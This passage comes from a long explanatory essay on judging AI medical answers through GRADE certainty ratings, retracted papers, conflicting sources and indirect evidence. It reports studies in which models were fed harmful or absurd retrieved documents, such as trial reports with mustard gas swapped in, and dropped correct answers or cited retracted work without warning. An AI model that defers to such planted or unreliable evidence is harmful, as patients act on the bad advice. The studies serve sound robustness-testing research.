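Reviewers can be highly certain both that a treatment works and that it causes serious harm, so high certainty alone does not determine what anyone should do. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) lists three primary considerations for a panel that takes the patient's point of view: the balance of benefits, harms and burdens, the certainty of the evidence, and patients' values and preferences. Costs, feasibility, acceptability and equity are secondary and matter most for decisions about whole populations.

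A panel makes a strong recommendation when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and a conditional (or weak) one when the balance is less clear. According to BMJ Best Practice, a strong recommendation implies that all or almost all people would choose the treatment, and a conditional one implies that informed people would make different choices. The wording often shows how strong a recommendation is. The European Society for Organ Transplantation's guideline on chronic lung allograft dysfunction, a long-term complication of lung transplants, uses "we recommend" for strong recommendations and "we suggest" for conditional ones. When a recommendation is conditional, clinicians should take time to help patients reach a choice that fits their own values. An AI answer that turns "we suggest" into "guidelines recommend" hides that the patient has a choice to make.

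In the pneumonia example, if the panel sets the MID at 10, it has moderate certainty that the drugs produce an important reduction in deaths. It would then list the other effects that matter to patients, including shorter hospital stays and harms such as raised blood sugar, and rate each one separately. Moderate certainty is usually enough for a strong recommendation, so the panel could make one if typical patients would consider the harms minor compared with 29 fewer deaths per 1,000. If the panel suspected a serious long-term harm but had low certainty about it, it would probably make only a conditional recommendation.

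To weigh unlike outcomes against each other, a panel has to say how much each one matters. Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE guidelines*, cite a panel of the American College of Chest Physicians that assumed a typical patient would consider preventing one stroke as valuable as avoiding three serious gastrointestinal bleeds. The balance for an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots but makes bleeding more likely, is then

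net benefit = 3 × (strokes prevented) − (serious bleeds caused)

Suppose the drug causes 15 serious bleeds per 1,000 patients (these figures are invented), and a patient considers a stroke three times as bad as a bleed. If the drug prevents 30 strokes per 1,000 patients at high risk, the net benefit is equivalent to avoiding 3 × 30 − 15 = 75 bleeds, which strongly favors treatment. If it prevents only 6 strokes per 1,000 patients at lower risk, the net benefit is 3 × 6 − 15 = 3, which is close to zero. A lower-risk patient who considers a stroke only twice as bad as a bleed gets 2 × 6 − 15 = −3 and should decline the drug. Two people can therefore agree on the evidence and rightly make different choices.

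Patients differ in how much risk of bleeding they would accept to prevent a stroke. When researchers asked people at risk of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that can cause strokes, most would accept a 22% risk of serious bleeding to lower their chance of a stroke by 8%. A few would accept only a small risk of bleeding. Andrews and colleagues conclude that a strong recommendation for warfarin, a common anticoagulant, is warranted only for patients with an appreciable risk of stroke.

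### Low certainty and strong advice

Low-certainty evidence normally allows only a conditional recommendation, because a person's attitude to risk then matters more. Andrews and colleagues illustrate this with hormone replacement therapy. In the 1990s, observational studies suggested that it substantially reduced heart disease in women after menopause, and equally weak evidence suggested that it increased breast cancer. Panels still issued recommendations that doctors took as strong, and many doctors urged patients to take hormones. Randomized trials later confirmed the increase in breast cancer and showed that hormones did not reduce heart disease, at least in women well past menopause. A conditional recommendation would have left room for cautious women to decline. An AI assistant at the time could have cited those guidelines accurately and given the same bad advice.

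Andrews and colleagues describe five situations in which a panel may make a strong recommendation despite low or very low certainty:

| What the evidence shows | Example | Strong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Low-certainty benefit when life is in danger | Vitamin K or plasma for a patient on warfarin with bleeding inside the skull | For treatment |
| Low-certainty benefit, with high-certainty harm or very high cost | Head-to-toe scans to screen for cancer | Against scanning |
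| Low-certainty evidence that two treatments work equally well, but high-certainty evidence that one does less harm | Drugs against the bacterium *H. pylori*, instead of radiation or surgery, for an early stomach lymphoma | For the drugs |
| High-certainty evidence that several treatments work equally well, but low-certainty evidence that some do harm | ACE inhibitors, a class of blood pressure drugs, in pregnancy | Against ACE inhibitors |
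| High-certainty modest benefit, with a low-certainty risk of catastrophic harm | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer | Against testosterone |

*When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, from the help pages for the guideline software MAGICapp, still listed these five situations in January 2025. In all five, the panel would have little to regret if later studies proved its recommendation wrong. Four of the five recommendations steer patients away from a known or possible harm. A warning can therefore belong prominently in an answer even when the evidence for it is weak, and an assistant that kept only well-established claims could make its answers less safe.

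### GRADE beside tests of source support

GRADE and the tests of source support have little in common beyond the fact that both compare a claim with evidence:

| | Tests of source support | GRADE: certainty rating | GRADE: recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit judged | A sentence or claim in an answer | The whole body of evidence for one outcome | A choice between two options for a defined group |
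| Question asked | Does this text support the claim? | How certain is it that the true effect lies beyond the threshold? | Do the benefits outweigh the harms and burdens for typical patients? |
| Who judges | Human raters or, more often, language models | Reviewers with training in research methods | A guideline panel |
| What is ignored | The quality of the source, missing studies, the reader and the alternatives | The balance with other outcomes, and the individual patient | The individual's own facts and values, and how others will reword the advice |
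| Premise covered | 1: the passage contains the claim | 2: the claim is well established | 5: acting is better than the alternatives, but only for typical patients |

Reviewers partly address premise 3, that the claim applies to this person, when they lower a rating for indirectness, but they are judging whether the evidence applies to a population. Neither method covers premise 4, which concerns omissions and the reader's understanding. An assistant can therefore still leave out a condition from a careful recommendation, as happened in the reply about nitrofurantoin.

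An AI answer can misreport evidence that has a high GRADE rating, so an evaluation of medical answers needs to use GRADE and also test whether the sources support the answers' claims.

### Objections to GRADE

Studies have found low agreement between raters using RoB 2, a leading tool for assessing bias in trials. Review teams also set different cut-offs for rating a trial as high-risk. Guyatt and colleagues mention three reviews that required one, two and three serious flaws respectively. They consider a cut-off of one or two reasonable and a higher one questionable, but admit that nobody knows how often a risk of bias produces bias, so there may be no right cut-off. Simpler tools may help, and Guyatt and colleagues recommend one called ROBUST-RCT, though few teams have used it yet.

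Panels can also reach different recommendations from the same evidence. Andrews and colleagues cite American and New Zealand panels that disagreed about colon cancer screening. They also describe a dispute over beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, for patients having surgery. In patients with typical risks, the drugs prevent heart attacks in about 1.5% and cause strokes in about 0.5%, so the right choice depends on how much worse a stroke is than a heart attack. Defenders of GRADE don't promise that panels will agree, but they want each panel to publish its reasons so that readers can see whether it disagreed with others about the evidence or about values. A bare citation to a guideline gives the reader only the conclusion, without those reasons.

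Another objection is that the low starting point treats very different non-randomized studies alike. Kolaski, Logan and Ioannidis (2023) point out in *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* that even trained methodologists often disagree about how to classify such studies, and that labels like "cohort study" do not show which biases a study is prone to. They conclude that these labels cannot place a study accurately in a traditional hierarchy of evidence. They do not direct this argument at GRADE, which they describe as widely endorsed, but it casts doubt on any rule that starts with the type of study.

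Guyatt and colleagues reply that hidden differences between groups are possible in every non-randomized study, and that reviewers can raise the rating when the effect is large. They also make an exception for harms that only treated people can suffer. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and bowel perforation in 0.85 per 1,000. Since these events are very rare without the procedure, the study gives high-certainty evidence without a comparison group. Reviewers can also use the ROBINS-I tool, which assesses hidden differences directly instead of assuming them at the start. The final ratings should be the same either way, but teams often find the tool hard to use correctly. For benefits, the hormone therapy case seems a good reason to keep starting non-randomized studies at a low rating by default.

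Critics also worry that a GRADE rating can make weak research look respectable. A letter to the BMJ responding to *Why Core GRADE is needed* complains that people often use GRADE this way instead of examining how the studies were designed. The letter's main example, breast cancer screening in the United States, is a poor one because, as the letter concedes, the panel did not formally use GRADE. But the worry has some basis, since a rating based on a careless review will have the same faults as the review. Kolaski and colleagues cite a sample of guidelines from 2017 and 2018 in which more than half did not apply even basic systematic methods to the evidence behind their recommendations. Pacheco and colleagues judged 70 of the 102 reviews they assessed to be of critically low quality, and none of the reviews that dealt only with safety had used GRADE.

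A question on Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* site shows how a rating can go wrong. A reviewer had one trial of a new treatment, with a handful of events in the control group and one in the treated group. The confidence interval excluded zero effect, and the reviewer believed that the rules on inconsistency and publication bias could not apply to a single study, so the evidence looked more certain than it was. According to the reply, the reviewer had misapplied the method. The trial was far too small for such a large effect, which justified lowering the rating by at least two levels, and reviewers may suspect publication bias even with only one study. The reply added that a rating should reflect the "educated, thoughtful gestalts", or overall impressions, of those who make it.

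This answers the particular complaint well, but it also shows that the rules alone do not produce the right rating. The freedom that lets a careful team correct a misleading result could also let a team with an interest in the treatment get the rating it wants. For cannabis, at least, the reviews that used GRADE did not inflate the evidence, since none rated it high.

### Ratings for groups and advice to one person

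Even a sound rating describes what happens in a group. Core GRADE takes the patient's perspective in the sense that its ratings and recommendations concern outcomes that matter to patients, but a panel never meets the person who will follow its advice. The size of the benefit alone can differ greatly between people with the same disease. In *Core GRADE 3*, Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues (2025) note that the relative effect of a treatment seldom varies between groups of patients, whereas their risk without treatment (the baseline risk) often does. The absolute benefit is

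risk difference = baseline risk × (1 − relative risk)

A treatment with a relative risk of 0.67 lowers a baseline risk of 30% by about 10 percentage points, and a baseline risk of 3% by about 1. "The treatment cuts the risk by a third" is true for both patients and may rest on high-certainty evidence, but perhaps only the high-risk patient will find the side effects worth bearing. Guideline panels can respond by writing separate recommendations for patients at different levels of risk. For example, indefinite anticoagulant treatment is seldom appropriate after a deep vein clot caused by surgery, because another clot is unlikely, but it may be essential for patients with a much higher risk of another.

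A panel cannot write a separate recommendation for every set of values. Andrews and colleagues describe Canadian guidelines on contraception for immigrants and refugees, in which the panel gave more weight to informed choice than to the risk of conflict within couples and families. The panel stated this openly, so a clinician who knows that avoiding conflict matters most to a particular family can see that the recommendation does not suit them. An AI assistant given only the guideline and a one-line question has no information about the family's priorities unless it asks.

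## When a reputable source is weak, disputed or out of date

A GRADE rating shows how much confidence a claim deserves, but most pages that AI assistants cite have no rating, so readers tend to judge a claim by its publisher. A publisher's good reputation is some evidence for premise 2, that the claim is well established, because respected journals and health services reject a lot of poor work. But claims from the same publisher can differ in certainty, since a leading journal publishes small early trials as well as large conclusive ones.

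Suppose a reputable journal publishes a trial of a new drug in 50 patients (the figures are invented). Ten of the 25 patients on placebo relapse, but only two of the 25 on the drug. The relative risk is 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.2, so an assistant can accurately report that the drug cut relapses by 80% in the trial. The 95% confidence interval, from 0.05 to 0.82, excludes 1, the value for no effect, but researchers would need about 350 patients in each group to detect a more plausible reduction of 25%. GRADE reviewers would probably lower their rating of the certainty of the evidence by two levels and write only that the drug may reduce relapses.

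Researchers who assess chatbots' citations often look at reputation too. In *Trust, truth and transparency*, Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026) put six common questions about surgery to nine chatbots and collected 1,249 references. Five of the chatbots invented no references, so fake citations are becoming less of a problem and the quality of the real ones matters more. The three clinicians rated each source from 1 to 5, guided by criteria such as authorship and disclosure. ChatGPT-5 Think's sources averaged about 4.5, while those from ChatGPT-5, which often cited blogs, health portals and Wikipedia, averaged 2.4.

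The clinicians' ratings agreed almost perfectly, perhaps because recognizing a good publisher is much easier than judging how certain a claim is. High scores largely reflected the type of source, and high-scoring sources were often journal articles, so the invented trial of 50 patients could have scored well.

### Early findings stated as fact

A model can drop a source's caution because the question doesn't allow a qualified answer. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of health questions that models must answer with only yes or no. One question is whether coffee can help you lose weight. The benchmark's correct answer is yes, and the evidence is a meta-analysis which found that caffeine "might promote" weight loss. A model that says yes is marked correct, although "possibly" would be closer to the evidence. The yes-or-no format makes the experiment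 cleaner, but it rewards unqualified answers that could mislead a patient.

The risk is greater when businesses already sell a treatment that researchers are still testing. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes how researchers at the Canadian university asked six chatbots whether stem cells can help with autism, Alzheimer's disease or cerebral palsy. They ran 540 queries across five cities and received 5,025 links. Of these, 23.4% led to for-profit businesses that sell treatments, 49.1% to research institutions and only 3.7% to government and other public bodies.

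For-profit providers accounted for 53% of the links from Meta's Llama, 28% from Gemini, 24% from ChatGPT, 8% from DeepSeek, 4% from Claude and 0.8% from Grok. Such a wide spread on the same questions suggests that developers can do a lot about the problem. Of the for-profit links, 17.3% went to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, an autism therapy that the researchers had not asked about. The researchers believe these clinics published pages on stem cells purely to appear in related searches. A retriever that ranks pages by how well they match a question will rank such pages highly.

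A small link beside a confident sentence can make a private clinic look like a reputable medical source, which it is not. Jeremy Snyder, who led the study, said that the chatbots present information "as a sort of ground truth". He called much of the science in this area promising, but said that researchers need to do much more before they can confirm any benefit for these conditions. Even a link to a university page about an early trial could therefore leave a parent too hopeful. The study counted links, so it does not show how many answers recommended stem cells or how many people contacted a clinic.

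### Retracted papers

Journals retract published papers that they find to be unreliable, for example because of faked data or serious errors. Copies without the retraction notice often stay in circulation. An AI answer that cites one of these copies can still pass a check that its sources support it, because the answer accurately reports what the paper says.

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted papers, made up of the ten most cited and five of the most recently retracted. The sample included papers from *Science* and *The Lancet*, among them Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper, which set off the scare about the MMR vaccine and autism. For each paper, the researchers asked each tool to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarize the paper,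 say whether it had been retracted and explain why.

| Tool | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Papers that appeared in topic overviews without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last three tools, which are made for research, did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these tools rely on their own databases, which may not be updated regularly with retraction notices, though the experiment could not test this. A doctor might well trust such a tool more than a general chatbot because it cites research papers. The figures for overviews may also overstate how well some tools did, since a tool that failed to find the paper counted as correct. Repeating a question could also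 change the result. For Consensus, the second answer received a different rating in a quarter of cases. The sample was small, and the paid versions may have done better.

The wording of a question can make a tool more likely to use a retracted paper. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, took 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked three chatbots which study had reached each paper's conclusion. A correct answer therefore had to name the retracted paper and include a warning. ChatGPT-4o used retracted papers in 74 answers and gave no warning in more than a third of them. Grok 3 used them in 69 and gave no warning in more than half. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers.

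A model may have learned about a retraction in training and still fail to mention it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. The models had no web access, but their training data ran until at least nine months later. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognized 18% of the retractions, Google's Gemma 3 27B recognized 16%, and DeepSeek R1 70B recognized 12%. When a model answered that a paper had not been retracted, its stated reason was often that the text provided did not mention a retraction. The models seem to have searched the abstract for a notice instead of using anything they had learned in training.

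Three other articles in the study happened to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. Given the full texts, the models recognized the retraction in eight of nine cases. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a retrieval system could avoid many of these errors by adding the retraction notice to the text the model reads. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend checking citations against either Crossref (a registry of scholarly publications) or the retraction notices in PubMed (the main database of medical research).

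Having the model spot bad papers by itself would be harder. When Thelwall asked the same models whether published articles contained "clear errors" in their methods, Gemma 3 flagged at least 97% of the articles from every journal tested, and GPT OSS flagged over 90% of the articles in most of the journals. Warnings on nearly every paper don't help a reader choose between them.

### Replaced guidance

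Old guidance is harder to screen out than a retracted paper because it may have been correct when it was published and carry no notice that it is out of date. The hormone therapy guidelines of the 1990s, for example, are still an accurate record of what their panels recommended. Guidance can also go out of date because circumstances change rather than the research, as when new virus variants made antibody treatments for COVID-19 ineffective. Someone has to remove outdated documents from a system's library, and a search of the open web will still find them.

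In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) studied how models answer medical questions when given old and new research together. They turned the headings of official Australian leaflets on 1,476 medicines into questions, such as what a patient should know before using the drug. For each question, they gave five small or mid-sized models up to five PubMed abstracts from 1975 to 2025. They selected either the most relevant abstracts, the ones that contradicted the others most, or the ones that contradicted them least. They scored each answer by how closely it resembled the leaflet.

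The average score for word overlap was about 13% lower with the most contradictory abstracts than with the most relevant ones, according to the published table (the text gives 18.2%). But it was also about 9% lower with the least contradictory abstracts, so most of the loss seems to come from using less relevant abstracts rather than from contradiction. Word overlap is also a poor guide to danger, because an answer can share nearly all its words with a leaflet and still get the dose wrong. The experiment also mixes the effects of age and disagreement, so it gives little idea of how often a model would follow a guideline that a newer one has replaced.

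A system that chooses sources by reputation can easily treat their findings as certain. Javadi and colleagues, for example, preferred the most-cited abstracts from each year, taking citations as a sign of impact and reliability. This is a common shortcut, but retracted papers can also be highly cited. Labenbacher and colleagues chose most of the retracted papers in their test because they had been cited so often.

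### Sources that contradict each other

Good sources can also disagree when neither is out of date. The eGFR limit for nitrofurantoin is 45 in the UK and 60 in New Zealand, so a woman with an eGFR of 50 could get opposite answers about the drug, each with a link to a national authority. If the assistant retrieves only one of the two pages, she will not learn that they disagree.

Zhang and colleagues tested how models answer health questions when given two documents that contradict each other. Their dataset, HealthContradict, has 920 such pairs covering 81 questions, each with an answer supported by scientific evidence. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models. Meditron3-8B is the last row's Llama model with extra medical training.

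| Model | No document | Correct document only | Incorrect document only | Both, correct one first | Both, incorrect one first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

The correct answer is "no" in 73.5% of cases, so a program that always answered "no" would have beaten every model that saw only the incorrect document. But the researchers had told the models to answer from the documents, so a model that repeated the incorrect one was following instructions. When given both documents, GPT-4o was more than 13 percentage points less accurate if the incorrect one came first, although the content was the same. Real systems usually order documents by how well they match the question, which has little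 to do with whether they are correct.

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, ran a similar experiment with 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about general health. Human assessors had already judged the documents for correctness, credibility and usefulness. The researchers gave each model a single helpful or harmful document, and a second model judged whether the answer took the right side on whether the treatment works. These are the percentages of right answers to neutrally worded questions:

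| Model and topic | No document | Helpful document | Harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, COVID-19 | 95.3 | 93.3 | 63.7 |
| Phi-4, general health | 66.7 | 96.5 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5, COVID-19 | 86.3 | 94.8 | 80.2 |
| GPT-5, general health | 81.6 | 98.7 | 43.4 |

The study shows that models defer to retrieved text. It does not show that good sources fail, because the harmful documents were not reputable, and assessors had marked them down for incorrect or misleading information. But a model that drops a correct answer after reading one bad web page seems likely to do the same after reading a retracted paper from a famous journal.

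The models resisted misinformation about COVID-19 better than misinformation about general health, which included toothpaste for pimples and duct tape for warts. Amirshahi and colleagues think developers may have trained the models with particular care on COVID-19. If so, people with less publicized conditions have less protection. The models also did much better when the retrieved text included helpful documents alongside the bad ones, which is a good reason to retrieve more than one source. The scores without documents come from only 22 or 27 questions, so small differences from them mean little.

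### Real trials with the treatment's name changed

A model could in principle protect the reader by noticing when evidence is implausible. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested this with trial reports that no sensible doctor would believe. They started with 203 questions that had clear answers in systematic reviews by Cochrane, an organization known for its rigor. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another, and comes with the reports of the randomized trials that the reviewers used, about two per question on average.

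The researchers then replaced the treatment's name throughout the question and the reports, and left everything else unchanged. The replacements were of four kinds:

- Invented words, such as "blirbex".
- Real medical treatments, usually ones for a different condition.
- Everyday objects, such as a bowling ball or a SIM card.
- Toxic or illicit substances, such as mustard gas or heroin, with "toxic dose" added to some of the names.

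The team tested nine models on the 809 altered questions in the resulting dataset, MedCounterFact: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini, three Llama models, two versions of OLMo 3, Qwen2.5-7B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model. The models could also answer "uncertain". The team measured how often they did so, and how often they gave the answer that Cochrane's reviewers had reached for the real treatment. A model that gave the reviewers' answer was treating mustard gas as if it were an ordinary drug.

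Without the trial reports, the models expressed some doubt about the altered treatments. With the reports, they chose "uncertain" less often and matched the original answer more often, for poisons much as for real drugs. Mo and colleagues conclude that the models "overwhelmingly accept" such evidence. No model refused to answer a question. For the poisons, the reasoning in up to 80% of responses gave no sign that anything was wrong. Some responses mentioned a problem but explained it away. One suggested that "SIM card" might mean some flat, possibly absorbable material. Neither the larger models nor the medical one did clearly better.

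Mo and colleagues also tried a skeptical prompt that told the models to question whether claims were plausible and to lean toward "uncertain" if the evidence looked weak or implausible. The models then answered "uncertain" more often, but they did not get much better at telling absurd evidence from sound evidence. For each model, the rate of "uncertain" answers was on average less than 13 percentage points higher for the altered treatments than for the real ones. Telling the model that it was an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer made no difference.

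In a case study of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, researchers trained a simple classifier to tell treatments from everyday objects by the model's internal activations, then used it to follow the word "toaster" through an altered report. At first the activations for "toaster" looked like those for an object, but after about six mentions they looked like those for a treatment. This did not happen when the researchers scattered the word through random sentences from trials. The model seems to have correctly represented the toaster as an object at first, then lost that representation as the report went on.

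Mo and colleagues think that a model should question very improbable evidence, as a healthcare provider would, and they found no point at which the models reliably began to do so. Arguably, the models did as they were told, since they were asked what the studies found, and the altered studies did find that heroin worked. Developers have spent years training models to follow their sources rather than their memory, and a model that rejected every surprising result would be useless for reading new research. Mo and colleagues accept much of this argument. They say that following the context is usually desirable and that they are not prescribing how models should respond to all such evidence.

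The objection is convincing for the invented words, because "blirbex" could be the name of a new drug, and a model has no good reason to reject it. It is much weaker for mustard gas, and weaker still under the skeptical prompt, where questioning the evidence was part of the task. A model can also be both faithful and safe by reporting what the studies found and adding that the reports cannot be right because mustard gas is a poison.

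A real Cochrane review is unlikely to recommend mustard gas, and all nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the study cannot show how often current assistants cause harm in this way. It does give reason to doubt that a model would notice subtler problems, such as a small trial or a withdrawn paper. Mo and colleagues tried having another model flag implausible evidence in advance, and having the model first answer from memory. Both steps made two of the smaller models somewhat more cautious, but those models still tended to accept the evidence, even when the prompt pointed out what was wrong with it.

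## When sound evidence does not apply to the person asking

A large, careful and current study can still mislead someone if it addressed a different question from theirs. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes an example from OpenEvidence, an AI search tool that its maker says almost two-thirds of American physicians use. Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues tested its advice on medicines and found mistakes in the dosing of a heart drug. On a question related to managing a miscarriage, the tool summarized research that did not apply. A doctor can catch a wrong dose by looking it up, but to catch research that doesn't apply, they have to compare the patients and treatments in the studies with the case at hand, even if the summary matches its sources.

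Premise 3, that the claim applies to this person, depends on that comparison. GRADE reviewers make the same comparison for groups of patients when they check evidence for indirectness.

### Comparing the question with the studies

Indirectness is a mismatch between the question being asked and the question the studies answered. Reviewers check for it by comparing the population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO) in their own question with those in the studies. Guyatt and colleagues point out that this comparison should use what happened in a study, which may differ from what was planned. Researchers may have wanted patients of every kind but enrolled only low-risk ones, or planned a long follow-up but run out of money. If reviewers judge that a mismatch is likely to change the size of the effect substantially, they lower the certainty rating by one level, or sometimes two.

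Systematic reviewers can usually avoid the problem by choosing studies that fit their question, but guideline panels have to answer doctors' and patients' questions with whatever evidence exists. An AI assistant is in the same position as a panel, since anyone can ask it anything.

The four elements of PICO are not equally likely to cause trouble:

| Element | Likelihood of lowering the rating | Typical mismatch |
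|---|---|---|
| Population | Low | The studies enrolled younger adults, and the patient is old. |
| Intervention | Intermediate | Many participants stopped taking the drug. |
| Comparison | Substantial, for new drugs when an effective treatment already exists | The trial used a placebo or an outdated treatment. |
| Outcome | High | The trial measured bone density instead of fractures. |

The relative effect of a treatment seldom varies between groups of patients, and Guyatt and colleagues say that this usually holds even when patients have other illnesses. Differences between a trial's participants and the person asking therefore matter less often than many people would expect. For example, a panel writing guidance on pancreatitis in children found very little evidence about antibiotics at that age, so it relied on evidence from adults. The adult evidence was less certain than trials in children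 would have been, but using it was more helpful than reporting that no evidence existed.

An automated check that flagged every difference between a reader and a trial's participants would therefore be useless. A woman of 82 with several illnesses differs from the participants in most trials, so she would see a warning on nearly every answer and could not tell which warnings mattered. They might also put her off treatments that would work for her. A useful check has to determine whether a difference interferes with how the treatment works. Nitrofurantoin reaches the bladder through the kidneys, so her kidney function matters. Her age matters mostly because it makes weak kidneys more likely.

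Guyatt and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning is less secure than a direct test. If trials enrolled both young and older people, reviewers can compare the two groups' results. If nearly all the participants were young, reviewers have to infer what would happen in older people from laboratory research or similar conditions, and they may be wrong.

### The treatment, the alternative and the outcome

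A treatment can look less effective than it is when a trial tests something other than what the person is asking about. In a trial of colonoscopy screening in Norway, Poland and Sweden, researchers assigned more than 84,000 people to be invited for screening or not. Over ten years, the invitation lowered the risk of colorectal cancer by 18% in relative terms, or about 2 cases per 1,000 people. But many of those invited never had the test. Only 33% had it in Poland, and even in Norway not much more than 60% did.

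Someone who asks an assistant "Should I have a colonoscopy?" wants to know what having the test would do for them. A further analysis of the Norwegian participants estimated that having it reduced the risk of colorectal cancer by 45%, or about 6 cases per 1,000 people, although this kind of analysis is more prone to bias. An answer that cited the 18% reduction among people invited to screening would report the trial correctly, and a health ministry planning a screening program could use it. But the person asking might skip a test that would help them perhaps three times as much as that answer led them to expect.

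A weak comparison usually makes the new treatment look better than it is. In eight trials, manufacturers compared newer antipsychotic drugs with haloperidol, an older drug, at a fixed dose of 20 mg a day. This was well above the recommended dose and made the newer drugs' advantage in side effects look larger than it was. An assistant could truthfully report that patients had fewer side effects on the new drug than on haloperidol, but a patient choosing between the two today would be offered a lower dose of haloperidol.

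Such designs are not rare. Of 49 American trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, seven started enrolling patients into a control group after a published study had shown that a better treatment existed. Among 453 later-stage trials of cancer drugs that Chinese review boards approved between 2016 and 2021, 60 had a suboptimal control group. A trial that compares a new treatment with a poor alternative also does not establish premise 5, because it does not show that the new treatment is better than the good ones.

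Outcomes are the most common source of trouble because researchers often measure a surrogate, something that stands in for what patients care about. Bone density stands in for fractures, and blood glucose for the long-term damage from diabetes. Treatments that improve a surrogate have often disappointed when later trials measured the real outcome. How far to lower the evidence rating depends on how well the surrogate predicts that outcome. For patients with kidney failure, Guyatt and colleagues would lower the rating by two levels if trials measured only calcium and phosphate levels instead of fractures and heart attacks. Bone density or calcium deposits in the heart's arteries may be better predictors, so relying on them could lower the rating by only one level.

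The fullest example concerns people with a narrowed mitral valve in the heart, who can have it widened either by open surgery or through a blood vessel. These patients need to know whether symptoms of heart failure will come back or get worse over the years, but none of the six trials, with 458 patients in all, measured that. The trials measured the area of the valve's opening at 30 months, which differed by 0.13 cm² between the two procedures, with a confidence interval that included no difference. The reviewers rated the evidence on long-term symptoms as very low quality, partly because the results were also imprecise and inconsistent.

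Suppose a patient asks an assistant which procedure is better at preventing breathlessness. If it replies that trials found little difference in symptoms, the reply should fail a careful check of whether the sources support it, because no trial measured symptoms. A reply that trials found little difference in valve area passes, but the patient may well understand it in the same way.

### The COVID-19 antibodies

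Differences in population matter less often, but one that interferes with how a drug works can reverse the advice. Sotrovimab and the combination casirivimab-imdevimab are antibody treatments that neutralize the virus that causes COVID-19 by binding to its spike protein. Randomized trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that they reduced deaths among infected patients, and the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended them.

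The omicron variant and its descendants then replaced the earlier viruses. Their spike protein had changed, and the antibodies neutralized them much less well in laboratory tests. In PICO terms, the population had changed because patients had caught a different variant. Nobody had run a trial of the antibodies in these patients. The WHO panel concluded that the old trials provided only very indirect evidence and that the antibodies were very unlikely to work, and it strongly recommended against using them.

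An assistant could tell a patient with omicron that "randomized trials found that these antibodies reduce deaths from COVID-19" and accurately cite the trial reports. The trials were sound, and a search for retraction notices would find no problems with them. But a patient who followed the answer would probably get a drug that did nothing, and might go without one that worked.

Ranking sources by type of study would not have helped. Laboratory tests normally count for much less than randomized trials, but they were decisive here because they examined the one step on which the treatment depended. Preferring the newest documents would have worked, but it would also discard old trials that still apply. Panels that write guidelines on diabetes technology face the same difficulty, because glucose monitors that once lasted a few days now last for weeks or longer. Some panels have excluded studies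 of obsolete devices, while others have kept them and lowered the certainty rating.

### When the same effect calls for opposite advice

GRADE's tolerance for differences between the people studied and the people being treated applies to relative effects. The absolute benefit still depends on baseline risk, and if the treatment also does harm, a difference in baseline risk can reverse the advice. Evidence can therefore pass a check for indirectness and still mislead a particular person.

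Suppose a drug reduces the risk of a heart attack by 25% and causes a serious bleed in 1 of every 100 people who take it (the figures are invented):

| Per 100 people treated | Baseline risk of 20% | Baseline risk of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks without the drug | 20 | 1 |
| Heart attacks prevented | 20 × 0.25 = 5 | 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 |
| Serious bleeds caused | 1 | 1 |
| Net effect | 4 fewer serious events | 0.75 more serious events |

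Of 400 low-risk people who take the drug, one avoids a heart attack and four have a serious bleed. Recommending the drug to them because it "cuts heart attacks by a quarter" would be bad advice, although it would be good advice for high-risk people.

The benefit and the harm balance at a baseline risk of

break-even risk = risk of harm / (w × relative reduction)

where w is how many times as bad a person considers a heart attack to be as a bleed. If the two are equally bad, so that w = 1, the break-even risk is 0.01 / 0.25 = 4%. For someone with a baseline risk of 1%, the drug makes sense only if they consider a heart attack more than four times as bad. The calculation assumes that everyone has the same chance of bleeding. In practice that chance can vary between patients too, which would move the break-even point.

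An assistant cannot get the reader's baseline risk from the trial report. It has to ask, use a medical record or send the reader to a risk calculator. If it can do none of these, it can still report the absolute risk reduction with the baseline risk it applies to, as in "5 fewer heart attacks per 100 people whose risk was 20%". A healthy 40-year-old may then notice that the figure is for people at higher risk.

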